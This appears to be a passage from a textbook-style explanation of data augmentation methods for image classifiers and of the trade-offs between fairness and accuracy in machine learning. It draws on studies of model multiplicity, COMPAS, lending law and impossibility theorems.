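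Shortcuts are often more predictive than the features a developer wants the model to use, as with the surgeons' ink marks in the skin-cancer data. Suppose feature 1 now equals the target plus an independent measurement error of variance 0.25, while feature 2 still matches the target exactly in training. A small amount of noise on feature 2 is no longer enough to make the model rely mainly on feature 1, because the noise must outweigh feature 2's greater accuracy.

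| Noise variance on feature 2 | w₁ | w₂ | Squared error on held-out data | Average prediction in use when t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

As the model relies less on the shortcut, its held-out error rises. A developer who chose the noise level by held-out error would therefore add no noise and keep the worst model, the one that relies most on the shortcut.

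Neural networks learn their own features, so a developer can rarely add noise to just one. But in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) analysed a two-layer convolutional network mathematically and found a comparable effect, which their experiments supported. Augmentation can change the relative importance of features, making the network more likely to learn informative ones that are otherwise hard to learn. The effect was stronger in non-linear models than in linear ones.

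### Flips, crops and mixed images

In image classification, the most common augmentations are flips and crops. The program mirrors each image with probability 0.5, then cuts out a randomly placed window, often after adding a border so that the image keeps its original size. Chen and colleagues trained ResNet18, a small image classifier, 15 times with each treatment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Flips alone and flips with crops both raised test accuracy, and the gains were especially clear with only half of the training data.

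Mirroring or cropping an image can make its label wrong. Mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the other side, so the label becomes wrong if the task is to detect a reversed heart. Cropping may remove a small object and leave its label on an image of the background.

Mixup, which Hongyi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes the answer along with the input. The program draws two training images and a random share a between 0 and 1, then blends both the images and their labels:

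x̃ = a·xᵢ + (1 − a)·xⱼ

ỹ = a·yᵢ + (1 − a)·yⱼ

With a = 0.7, mixing a cat image with a dog image produces a faint double exposure labelled "70% cat, 30% dog". The developer is now claiming that the prediction should change linearly from one label to the other as the image changes from cat to dog. This discourages abrupt changes in confidence between training examples.

CutMix (2019) pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label between them in proportion to area. On a 32 × 32 image, a 16 × 16 patch of a dog photograph covers a quarter of a cat photograph, so the label becomes 75% cat and 25% dog. The model has to recognise objects from parts of them. But if the patch contains only grass from behind the dog, training rewards the model for associating grass with dogs.

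### AugMix and its consistency penalty

AugMix combines several simple operations and adds an explicit penalty. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, describe how it works:

1. The program sends copies of an image through three parallel chains by default. Each chain applies one to three randomly chosen operations of random strength.
2. It blends the three results with random weights that add up to 1.
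3. It blends this mixture with the original image, again in random proportions.

The list of operations excludes any that overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions, so that the benchmark tests the model on changes not used in training.

The program makes two such versions of each image and compares the model's predictions for them with its prediction for the original. If p, p₁ and p₂ are the three sets of class probabilities and M is their average, the consistency penalty is

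JS = ⅓ [KL(p, M) + KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose a model choosing between cat and dog gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for both altered versions. The average is 0.7 and the penalty is about 0.054. The penalty pushes the probabilities together even though the model classifies all three inputs as cat.

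This calculation does not use the correct label. A model that gave every image the same probabilities would have a consistency penalty of zero, and only the ordinary loss prevents that outcome. Like a fairness penalty, the consistency penalty has a weight λ that balances it against the ordinary loss, but it measures differences between versions of one image instead of between groups of people.

### Changing the style

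Geirhos and colleagues observed that networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects more by texture than by shape. Style transfer reduces this tendency by changing the textures in the training images. For example, a separate network gives a photograph of an elephant random colours and surface patterns while keeping its outlines, and the label remains "elephant". Texture then no longer predicts the label reliably, much as noise made feature 2 less reliable in the example above.

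StyleAug (2019) randomises the texture and colour of training images while preserving the shapes in them. DeepAugment produces a wider range of distortions by passing images through an image-to-image network whose parameters have been randomly changed. Both methods rely on texture and colour being irrelevant to the correct label, but for a classifier of skin conditions, texture and colour may be most of the evidence.

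### Adversarial training

The methods so far choose changes at random. Adversarial training looks for the change that does the most harm to the current model:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), over all changes δ of size at most b

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual method for the inner maximisation. The program calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and shrinks the total change if it exceeds the budget b. After repeating these steps several times, it updates the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss on the altered image. It must restart the search for the next batch because the worst change depends on the parameters.

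A linear model shows how this differs from random noise. If b limits the overall length of δ, the worst-case squared error is

(|y − w·x| + b‖w‖)²

The adversary pushes the prediction further in the direction it is already wrong, by up to b‖w‖. Random noise of the same length points mostly in directions that barely affect the prediction. In a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 input values, such noise typically moves a linear score only about 1/55 as far.

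Despite this stronger effect, adversarial training does not identify shortcuts. In the example where both features match the target exactly, limiting the adversary's change to a small overall length leads to equal weights of ½, and the model again predicts zero once feature 2 reverses. If the limit applies to each feature separately, every model with non-negative weights that add up to 1 has the same worst-case error, so adversarial training does not determine which of these models is learned. To select the weights (1, 0), the developer would have to let the adversary alter only feature 2.

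Wang and colleagues compare random and adversarial methods by their diversity and hardness. They altered 300 training images from each of three classes and plotted the internal features that an ordinary classifier computed for the altered versions. AugMix, a random method, spread each class over a wider region but placed few images near the boundaries between classes. PGD, an adversarial method, produced images close to the boundaries but concentrated them in a small region.

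AugMax picks operations at random, as AugMix does, but searches for the blending weights that maximise the loss. Training on ImageNet took about 1.5 times as long as with AugMix, compared with roughly ten times for traditional adversarial training. Replacing AugMix's images with these harder ones improved robustness only marginally. Larger gains also required a redesigned normalisation layer, the part of the network that rescales internal features, to handle the more varied images.

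### Images from generative models

A generative model can supply new training examples instead of altering existing ones. In a conditional generative adversarial network, a generator produces images for a requested class, which serves as their label, while a second network is trained to distinguish them from real images. Data augmentation GANs, which Antoniou and colleagues proposed in 2017, generate images from a real image and a random vector. The second network receives pairs of images and is trained to distinguish pairs in which the second image is real from those in which it was generated from the first. The generator thus learns how related images differ.

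Generating new training images with a model removes the need to specify which changes leave the correct label the same, but the developer must trust the generator to have learned them. If it produces an ambiguous animal when prompted with "wolf", the classifier trains on a label that may be wrong. A generator can also reproduce misleading associations from its own training data. If nearly all the wolves in that data stood in snow, its new wolves probably will too, and the extra images will strengthen the classifier's association between wolves and snow.

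### Averaging over a group of transformations

Bishop's derivation explains the effect of adding noise, but not why mirrored photographs help. Chen and colleagues explain this using group theory. A group is a set of transformations that includes leaving the input unchanged. Every transformation in the set can be undone by one in the set, and applying any two in succession has the same effect as applying a single one from the set. Rotations form a group, as does the pair "leave alone" and "mirror". An input's orbit is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce.

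Training on a random version at each step minimises, on average, the loss averaged over every orbit:

L̄(θ, x) = average of L(θ, gx) over all g in the group

Suppose first that the group leaves the distribution of the data exactly unchanged, so that, for instance, each photograph is as likely to occur as its mirror image. Averaging then keeps the expected loss the same and reduces its variance:

variance of L = variance of L̄ + average variance within an orbit

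For example, suppose a model's loss is 0.2 on one photograph and 0.6 on its mirror image, and 0.4 and 0.8 on a second pair. If all four images are equally likely, the mean loss is 0.5 and the variance is 0.05. The orbit averages of the two pairs are 0.4 and 0.6, which have the same mean but a variance of 0.01. Averaging removes the other 0.04, which was variation within the pairs. The training loss and the resulting model then depend less on which photographs happened to be in the sample.

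Chen and colleagues tested the size of this benefit on an artificial problem with 100 measurements, in which reversing the order of the measurements did not change their distribution. Augmentation halved the average squared error of the estimates, because it effectively provided two measurements of each quantity instead of one. Larger groups of transformations can help more. In a simplified two-layer network whose d inputs could be shifted in a circle, the gain in statistical efficiency was about d/2. That calculation assumes a quadratic activation function and far more data than parameters, neither of which is typical of modern networks.

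Real data rarely have an exact symmetry, and here augmentation can introduce a bias. Suppose the true brightness is 1.0 on the left of a scene and 1.2 on the right, and every measurement has an independent error of variance 1. With n measurements of each side, separate averages have an expected squared error of 1/n. Treating mirror images as equivalent pools the two sides, which halves the variance but centres both estimates on 1.1. The expected squared error becomes

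1/(2n) + 0.01

Pooling is better with fewer than 50 measurements per side and worse with more. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off, in which the possible bias depends on the Wasserstein distance between the original and transformed data. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The bias that augmentation adds may matter less when the model could not fit the truth anyway. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) examines linear models fitted to fixed, random transformations of the inputs, a common simplified substitute for neural networks. Across the range of augmentation strengths used in practice, variance fell while bias stayed largely unchanged. Bias rose markedly only at unrealistically high strengths. The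 proposed reason is that these models already had a large bias, so the added bias was negligible by comparison. In the brightness example, the separate averages had no bias to begin with, so all of the bias came from augmentation.

The group account does not cover every augmentation method. Chen and colleagues call noise-based augmentation "fundamentally different", because adding noise always spreads the data out and so changes the data's distribution. Crops and style transfer do not strictly form a group, because they discard information and cannot be undone. Even when the data have a real symmetry, standard augmentation may not be the best way to use it. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that an algorithm sometimes has to distinguish original from transformed examples to reach the best possible accuracy.

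### Flat minima

More recently, Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, aim to cover many kinds of augmentation with one account and to explain robustness to changes absent from training. Their account is based on how the loss responds to small changes in the model's parameters. Such changes hardly raise the loss at a flat minimum but raise it steeply at a sharp one. Researchers have often associated flat minima with better performance on new data.

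Yoo and Yoon show that, to a linear approximation, every small change to a model's input is equivalent to some change to its parameters, and vice versa. For example, if a model multiplies its input by 2, changing the input from 5 to 5.1 raises the output from 10 to 10.2, and so does changing the parameter from 2 to 2.04 while the input stays at 5. A model with low loss on all inputs near the training examples must therefore also keep a low loss when its parameters change slightly.

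This only works if augmentation covers the surroundings of each example. Yoo and Yoon assume that every altered version within some radius of the original has a probability above zero. A larger radius guarantees a flatter minimum. The theory does not cover Mixup because Mixup changes the labels.

The condition is strict because the altered versions must surround the original image on all sides. Adding Gaussian noise to every pixel meets it, since the noise can move an image in any direction. AugMix versions of an image depend only on the choice of operations and about a dozen random numbers, so they cannot fill a region in a space of thousands of pixel values. Yoo and Yoon measured how far altered images were from the originals. Those distances show whether any are close to the original, but not whether they surround it.

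On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 9.9% of AugMix images were within a distance of 0.5. The figure was 3.8% for RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations, and 0.1% for PixMix, which blends in other pictures. It was about 0.01% for DeepAugment and zero for StyleAug. On CIFAR-10, AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix gave flatter minima than training without them on all three of the paper's measures, while StyleAug gave sharper minima on two. This broadly fits the theory, but DeepAugment had the flattest minimum on one measure and a sharper one than the baseline on another.

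Robustness did not consistently increase with density either. PixMix did better than AugMix on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, although far fewer of its augmented images were close to the originals. StyleAug produced no images close to the originals, yet it had the highest accuracy on PACS, which tests whether models can transfer between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These results conflict with Yoo and Yoon's claim that denser coverage brings larger gains.

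The theory also gives only a weak guarantee under new conditions. Its upper bound on the error includes the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and deployment distributions assign to any one event, and augmentation does not reduce this term. For clean and heavily blurred photographs, the difference is close to 1 because a simple detector could separate them almost perfectly. If the loss runs from 0 to 1, the bound then rules out almost no values of the error.

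### How far augmentation moves a model

*How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (He, Williams and Harvey, 2026) measures how much augmentation changes a model compared with an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, which neither earlier account does. The researchers studied classifiers trained mainly on CIFAR-10. They recorded each network's internal responses to 10,000 unaltered test images and treated the responses as a cloud of points. They then compared networks by measuring how much the shapes of their clouds differed, ignoring position, size, rotation and reflection.

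In one experiment, Gaussian noise was added to a square patch of each training image, and training was repeated with three seeds. At low noise levels, augmentation changed the representation about as much as rerunning the training with a new seed did. Above a noise strength of about 0.2, augmentation had a larger effect than a new seed.

Different augmentations also moved the networks in different directions. He and colleagues applied eight methods at four strengths each and found angles of about 60 to 81 degrees between the methods' paths. Two random directions in a space with around a million dimensions would almost always be very close to 90 degrees apart, so the methods had something in common but were far from interchangeable. Averaging the predictions of two networks trained with different methods tended to raise accuracy more when their paths were further apart.

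## The case that steering costs little

A fairness penalty or an augmentation method changes which model training produces. On the optimistic view, this need not reduce accuracy, because the original model was only one of many that were equally accurate. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that a developer can choose among such models for fairness, robustness or ease of explanation and keep the same accuracy.

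Black and colleagues also argue that ignoring these properties is not neutral, because a developer who selects on accuracy alone may end up with one of the least fair models in the set. They cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that a person has no claim to the model that would have accepted them over an equally accurate one that would not.

This freedom need not disappear as models improve. Black and colleagues prove that models must increasingly agree as they approach the best possible predictor, but current models are still well short of that limit. The complex models that often achieve higher accuracy are also more sensitive to small changes in training, so greater accuracy can come with more disagreement between models.

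Black and colleagues use "equal accuracy" to mean a difference too small to matter in practice, such as 97.8989% against 97.8990%. Much of the evidence for their view allows differences of up to one or two percentage points. It can therefore support the claim that steering reduces accuracy only slightly, but not the claim that it doesn't reduce accuracy at all.

### How much good models differ in fairness

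Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, measured how much the gap between groups can vary among models whose loss stays below a limit. Their method, FaiRS, finds the smallest and largest possible gap. They limit the loss rather than the gap because a bank, for example, may know what default rate it can tolerate but not what difference between groups is acceptable.

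They applied FaiRS to data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the commercial tool COMPAS had scored for risk of reoffending. The candidates were logistic regression models that used only a defendant's age and number of prior offences. Each had a training loss within 1% of COMPAS's. The table gives the average predicted risk for Black defendants minus the average for white defendants, measured on separate test data.

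| Defendants compared | Smallest difference in the set | Largest difference in the set | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

A developer who looked only at the loss could have chosen a model anywhere in these ranges. The first range includes zero, so the developer could have equalised average predicted risk with almost no increase in loss. The other two ranges exclude zero, so among these models, some difference between Black and white defendants with the same outcome remained unless the developer accepted a higher loss. COMPAS had a larger difference than any of the candidates on all three measures, so a court or regulator could ask why its users needed it.

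The lower limits apply only to models with these two inputs, and a broader set of models might include fairer ones. The data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail.

A similar omission affects lenders, who see repayment only for the loans they make. Coston and colleagues studied 7,414 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. More than half of the loans never went ahead because the applicant or the bank turned them down. Only 2% of the funded loans, about 67, had defaulted within five months. To have an outcome for every applicant, the researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults from models of the real ones. They then trained models as if they knew only the outcomes of the funded loans and had to estimate the rest.

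FaiRS reduced the difference in predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and those from other regions, with an AUC comparable to that of the original models. But testing the models only on funded applicants underestimated this difference for every method. A bank that checks a model only on its own borrowers may therefore think the model is fairer than it is. The estimates for unfunded applicants also assume that the recorded features capture everything that affected both the funding decision and the risk of default.

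### Deliberate and arbitrary choices

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, compared the fairest model in the set with models picked from it at random. Their analysis also explains why a gap can be cheap to close. Suppose an applicant will repay with probability p. The most accurate rule approves anyone with p above 0.5, and reversing that decision lowers the expected number of correct decisions by

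|2p − 1|

Reversing a decision loses, on average, 0.9 of a correct decision when p = 0.95, but only 0.1 when p = 0.55. Suppose a bank has 500 applicants in each of two groups and approves 10 percentage points more of group A. It can close the gap by refusing 25 more people in group A and approving 25 more in group B. If all 50 have a p between 0.45 and 0.55, the bank loses on average at most 5 correct decisions in 1,000, or half a percentage point of accuracy. As in the two-group example, further adjustments lose more accuracy as the bank runs out of uncertain cases.

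Dai and colleagues applied this reasoning to three standard datasets. They could remove the whole difference in approval rates at a tolerance ε of about 0.004 on German Credit, which has 1,000 records, and below 0.005 on Heritage Health, which has 184,308. On Adult they needed slightly more than 0.02. A loss of half a point would be hard to detect on a dataset the size of German Credit, where an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points.

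Choosing models at random reduced the gap much less than choosing them deliberately. The random draws on German Credit used ε = 0.02, five times the tolerance that was enough to remove the gap deliberately, yet only the fairest 2.5% of the models drawn cut the gap by 46% or more. Dai and colleagues suggest that a developer could get such a model by taking the fairest of 40 draws, but 40 draws include one only about 64% of the time. On Heritage Health, drawing from all possible models barely reduced the gap, while drawing only from logistic regression models reduced it more.

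A larger tolerance gives a developer many more models to choose from. For small ε and evenly spread levels of certainty, the number of models in the set is roughly

exp(Nπ√(ε/3))

where N is the number of records, and a "model" is any assignment of decisions to those records. German Credit closely follows this formula. It gives about 10⁵⁶ models at ε = 0.005 and 10¹¹¹ at ε = 0.02. But in large datasets almost all of these models use nearly the whole tolerance. A developer who sets ε at 0.02 and picks at random should expect to lose about two points of accuracy, probably without closing the gap. A deliberate search can stop as soon as the gap is gone.

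Many decisions can also change even when accuracy falls only slightly. On German Credit, the model that closed the gap at ε = 0.004 reversed 11.6% of the most accurate model's decisions about women and 3.3% of those about men. Randomly drawn models reversed 6.2% and 5.1%, respectively.

These results describe all the models in the set, but Dai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may be unable to reach some of them. They also had to estimate each person's true probability, although two methods gave similar results. For approval rates, their solution amounts to a separate threshold for each group, so it requires knowing each applicant's group when the decision is made. A fairness penalty that uses group membership only during training can at best approximate these thresholds, and may reduce accuracy more.

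### Evidence from public programmes

The most practical evidence comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They examined four problems in which an organisation has fewer places than people or projects in need:

- Johnson County, Kansas, could offer mental-health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
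- San José, California, could not inspect all of its 4,500 multi-unit properties every year.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support students at risk of dropping out, and the study selected 10,000 from a yearly group of about 300,000.
- DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for teachers, served as a hypothetical case in which staff could help 1,000 projects at risk of missing their funding goals.

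The first three came from work with the organisations. The researchers measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that were in need. For fairness, they compared recall across groups, meaning the share of each group's needy cases that the programme reached. Recall is the same as the true-positive rate, which is used to define equal opportunity.

Without adjustment, recall differed considerably between groups in every problem. In the jail programme it was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and in the student programme the disparity reached 250%. The researchers then chose a separate threshold for each group to equalise recall while keeping the total number of places the same. They set the thresholds on data from one period and tested them on data from a later one. Recall became much more equal, and average precision changed by no more than one percentage point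 in any problem.

None of these changes in precision was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.47 and 0.84. That alone is weak evidence that steering has little effect on precision, because real differences are easy to miss with few time periods. The size of the changes is more informative. One percentage point is 5 of the 500 places in the jail programme, or 100 of the 10,000 in the student programme.

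Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small loss of accuracy. When places are scarce, people in need are common on both sides of the cut-off, so the programme can swap a needy person in one group for a needy person in another. The models may also have predicted need about equally well in each group. The researchers expect a larger loss where places are plentiful, or where the features predict need much better for one group.

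The study gives only indirect support for fairness penalties, because the researchers adjusted the outputs of finished models. They considered the method of Zafar and colleagues but judged it poorly suited to filling a fixed number of places. The study also does not support training many models and picking the fairest, because every unadjusted model the researchers tried in the jail programme had a significant disparity.

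### Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

The existence of equally accurate models matters in the United States because of the doctrine of disparate impact, which applies to credit, housing and employment. Dai and colleagues describe three steps in such a case:

1. The plaintiff shows that a firm's system gives opportunities to protected groups at different rates.
2. The firm argues that the difference is a business necessity, for instance because its model is as accurate as possible and the accuracy depends on the difference.
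3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need.

If many models are equally accurate, the plaintiff can point to more alternatives and the firm's defence is harder to sustain. In 2022 Black and colleagues applied this reasoning to the official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The commentary barred lending practices with a disproportionately negative effect unless they met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably achieve as well by less disparate means. The researchers concluded that a lender runs a legal risk if it does not adopt the least discriminatory of its equally accurate models.

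Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) later argued in a legal article that firms should have to search for such a model before they use a model. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that courts have in some cases placed the burden of a "reasonable search" on the defendant. Some firms, mostly financial institutions, already search, though Dai and colleagues cite experts who describe the practice as uneven.

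How a firm may search for a fairer model is also contested. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from considering race or sex in a lending decision, which rules out the separate thresholds that improved fairness with so little loss in performance in the studies above. Legal scholars disagree about how far a developer may use information about race or sex during training. Using it only to compare finished models is more cautious, but Dai and colleagues found this less effective.

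In 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Dai and colleagues argue that the order did not change the written law and that firms could still face liability. Their argument is less secure for lending than for areas where Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into statute. As Black and colleagues note, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not contain the doctrine, which rests on formal guidance. An agency can revise guidance without Congress, so lenders could lose their duty under the doctrine without any change to the Act. With less federal enforcement, most of the pressure to search for less discriminatory models would have to come from private plaintiffs and the states.

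### Scarce places

Jain and colleagues doubt that a search among good models achieves much of the possible gain in fairness when places are scarce. An employer with 25 qualified applicants and 10 jobs can choose among more than 3.2 million equally useful groups. A search among good models will find few of these groups, because the models tend to rank the same people at the top.

The researchers simulated a hospital programme using data modelled on real patients. In one version, 1,000 patients competed for 250 places, and about 320 of them qualified because they would have several chronic illnesses in the following year. The researchers produced models in four ways, such as varying the features or resampling the training data, and kept those within 0.01 of the best validation loss. They then calculated the ratio of average illness among the selected Black patients to that among the selected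 white patients. A ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place.

The lowest ratio each method of producing models could achieve was between 1.12 and 1.19. An ideal selection with the same share of qualified patients had a ratio of 0.86. But the researchers made this selection by ranking patients on their illnesses in the following year, which no hospital could know in advance, so the comparison exaggerates how much fairness a better search could recover.

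Their finding about repeated rejection does not depend on that ideal. About 88% of the places went to qualified patients, so any one model rejected roughly 100 of the 320 qualified patients (32%). Depending on how the researchers produced the models, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients received no place from any of them. At the upper end, nearly everyone rejected by one model was rejected by all the others. If several hospitals each chose a different good model, these patients would still not get a place at any of them.

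Jain and colleagues trace part of the problem to the data. Among equally sick patients, all the good models gave Black patients lower scores, so a developer couldn't remove the bias by choosing a different one of these models. They propose giving some places by lottery to patients near the cut-off and report that this beat all four ways of producing models on every fairness measure, but their results are more mixed. In the version above, the lottery's ratio was 1.11, almost the same as for the best search. When 550 patients qualified, it was 1.14, worse than the 1.10 they found by varying the features.

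None of the four methods was designed to improve fairness, so these results are stronger evidence against searching among ordinary models than against steering. Rodolfa and colleagues also studied decisions about who gets a limited number of places, and they greatly reduced the differences in recall with little loss of accuracy once they used group membership directly. But the two studies measured fairness differently, and neither tested whether a fairness penalty would have helped the hospital's Black patients.

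### Meeting the metric by luck or design

A developer who compares many models can also mistake luck for fairness. Suppose 40 models all approve 60% of group A and 50% of group B, a true gap of 10 percentage points, and the developer tests each on 250 applicants per group. Each measured gap has a standard error of about 4.4 points. If the errors were independent, the smallest of the 40 measured gaps would average less than one point. In practice the developer would test all the models on the same applicants, so the errors would be correlated and the smallest measured gap would be closer to the true one.

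Rodolfa and colleagues had a similar problem when they combined the models that performed best for each group. For Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the jail programme's population, the combined model equalised recall less reliably than a single adjusted model. They suspected that they had picked models whose precision for this small group was high by chance. When they resampled the data to raise the group's share above 20%, the combined model became competitive. Jain and colleagues also cite work by Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) and by Laufer and colleagues (2024) in which models that looked less discriminatory on one population could be more discriminatory on another.

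A defender of penalties can reply that a developer who fixes the penalty and its weight in advance, trains one model and tests it once has not chosen the best-scoring of several models. In the example above, the measured gap would still have a standard error of 4.4 points, but it would be as likely to overstate the true gap as to understate it.

This advantage shrinks once the developer tries several weights. If six weights all left a true gap of 10 points, the lowest of six independent measurements would average about 4.4. Fixing the penalty in advance also does not guarantee a small gap on new data, because training can fit the penalty too closely to the training examples and results vary between runs. But someone who searches can get the same protection by choosing the model on one set of data and measuring its gap on another. Rodolfa and colleagues tested their thresholds on a later period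 in this way, and the improvement in recall largely held.

Testing on new data won't expose a developer who deliberately meets a fairness metric without serving its purpose. Black and colleagues warn that a firm could look for a model that avoids controversial features but makes the same predictions as one that uses them. The firm could then defend an avoidable disparity by pointing to a procedure that looks harmless. A lender could also find several models that satisfy the four-fifths rule and choose the one that gives the disadvantaged group its extra approvals only on the smallest loans. That model would still satisfy the rule on any new sample of applicants.

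A lender could abuse a penalty fixed in advance just as easily, by writing a penalty on approval rates that leaves out loan size. To detect this, a regulator would have to examine outcomes the lender did not target, such as the amounts lent to each group.

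## The case that steering has a price

In some situations, any model with the desired property must make more errors, whichever method the developer uses. Researchers have proved this for one measure of fairness and one kind of robustness. How far their proofs apply in practice depends on what the recorded labels mean and how the data are distributed.

### Demographic parity with unequal base rates

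A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive, such as the share who would repay a loan. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that a model can't both meet demographic parity and be fully accurate for two groups with different base rates.

Let p_A and p_B be the base rates, and let q be the share of each group that the model approves. If q is below p_A, the model wrongly refuses at least p_A − q of group A. If q is above p_A, it wrongly approves at least q − p_A. Its error rate in group A is therefore at least |p_A − q|, and the same reasoning applies to group B. Adding the two gives

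error in A + error in B ≥ |p_A − q| + |q − p_B| ≥ |p_A − p_B|

The last step holds because the distance from p_A to p_B by way of q can't be shorter than the direct distance.

In Zhao and Gordon's version of the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. Under demographic parity, the error rates for men and women must therefore add up to at least 19.7%, so at least one group must have an error rate of 9.85% or more. This is true even of a model that is given everyone's true income. If it predicts a high income for 20% of each group, it misclassifies 11% of the men and 8.7% of the women.

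If the approval rates still differ by g, the lower limit falls to |p_A − p_B| − g. Zhao and Gordon tested this on the Adult dataset by applying adversarial debiasing to a neural network's internal features instead of its output.

| Penalty weight | Gap in predicted high incomes | Lower limit on summed error | Actual summed error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.189 | 0.008 | 0.275 | 0.157 |
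| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.007 | 0.278 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0.286 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.295 | 0.166 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.169 | 0.360 | 0.201 |

Exact parity requires a summed error of at least 0.197, but this network's summed error was already 0.275 without a penalty. The theorem alone therefore does not show that parity would make the network any less accurate. The limit is a serious restriction only for models that are close to perfect.

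A weight of 5 removed 83% of the gap and added only 0.9 percentage points to the overall error. Raising the weight to 50 barely reduced the gap further but added another 3.5 points. The error was then about halfway between its original level and 24.6%, the error of a model that predicts a low income for everyone.

The theorem also applies only to demographic parity. A perfect model can satisfy equal opportunity and equalised odds, so neither has a lower limit of this kind. The negligible losses that Rodolfa and colleagues found when they equalised recall are therefore consistent with Zhao and Gordon's proof.

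### Calibration and equal error rates

Equalising error rates has a different price, which is the loss of another form of fairness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, examined scores that estimate a probability, such as the chance of repaying a loan. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% repay, and likewise for every other score.
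- Balance for the positive class: people who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who would default have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend equalised odds from decisions to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly.

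A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of those who would repay and y the average score of those who would default. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p

which rearranges to

(1 − p)·y = p·(1 − x)

If two groups have different base rates, calibrated scores can give them the same x and y only when prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). In the bank example, the base rates were 60% in group A and 30% in group B. If people who would repay average 0.8 in both groups (x), calibration requires the average for defaulters (y) to be 0.30 in group A and about 0.09 in group B.

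Zhao and Gordon cite a similar theorem by Alexandra Chouldechova for yes-or-no decisions. If base rates differ and the model is imperfect, a bank that meets equalised odds cannot make approval indicate the same chance of repayment in both groups. If the bank refused four more defaulters in group A to meet equalised odds, 48 of its 52 borrowers in group A would repay (92%), compared with 24 of its 31 in group B (77%).

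This conflict was behind a public dispute about COMPAS. Critics showed that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both claims can be true, and where reoffending rates differ, no imperfect tool could meet both standards.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the three conditions can nearly hold if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. Their results cover any way of producing scores, including human judgement, so an unsteered model can't satisfy all three conditions either. A fairness penalty only influences which of them the model violates.

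### How often mitigation methods lower performance

The broadest evidence on the typical downsides of steering comes from *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022). They tested 17 methods, counting variants, on eight tasks. Each task combined one of five standard datasets with a protected attribute, such as the Adult dataset with sex. They applied each method to seven types of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, and repeated every test 50 times with new random splits of the data.

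The methods significantly lowered performance in 53% of scenarios, averaged over 11 performance measures, and accuracy fell in 66%. They significantly improved fairness in 46% of scenarios, averaged over four fairness measures, ranging from 59% for the gap in approval rates to 24% for the gap in error rates. Both fairness and performance got worse in 25% of cases. The most successful method, Fairway, gave the best trade-off in 30% of scenarios. It removes ambiguous training examples and then tunes the model for both fairness and performance.

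Two of the 17 methods, the mutual-information penalty (prejudice remover) and adversarial debiasing, are penalties described earlier. The table compares them with Fairway and with reweighting, which changes only how much each training example counts. Each rank is a method's average position among all 17, and lower is better.

| Method | Rank: preserving accuracy | Rank: gap in approval rates | Rank: gap in true-positive rates | Rank: gap in error rates | Scenarios with the best trade-off |
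|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover | 7 | 6 | 8 | 13 | 18% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 5 | 10 | 13 | 8 | 16% |
| Reweighting | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 13% |
| Fairway | 2 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 30% |

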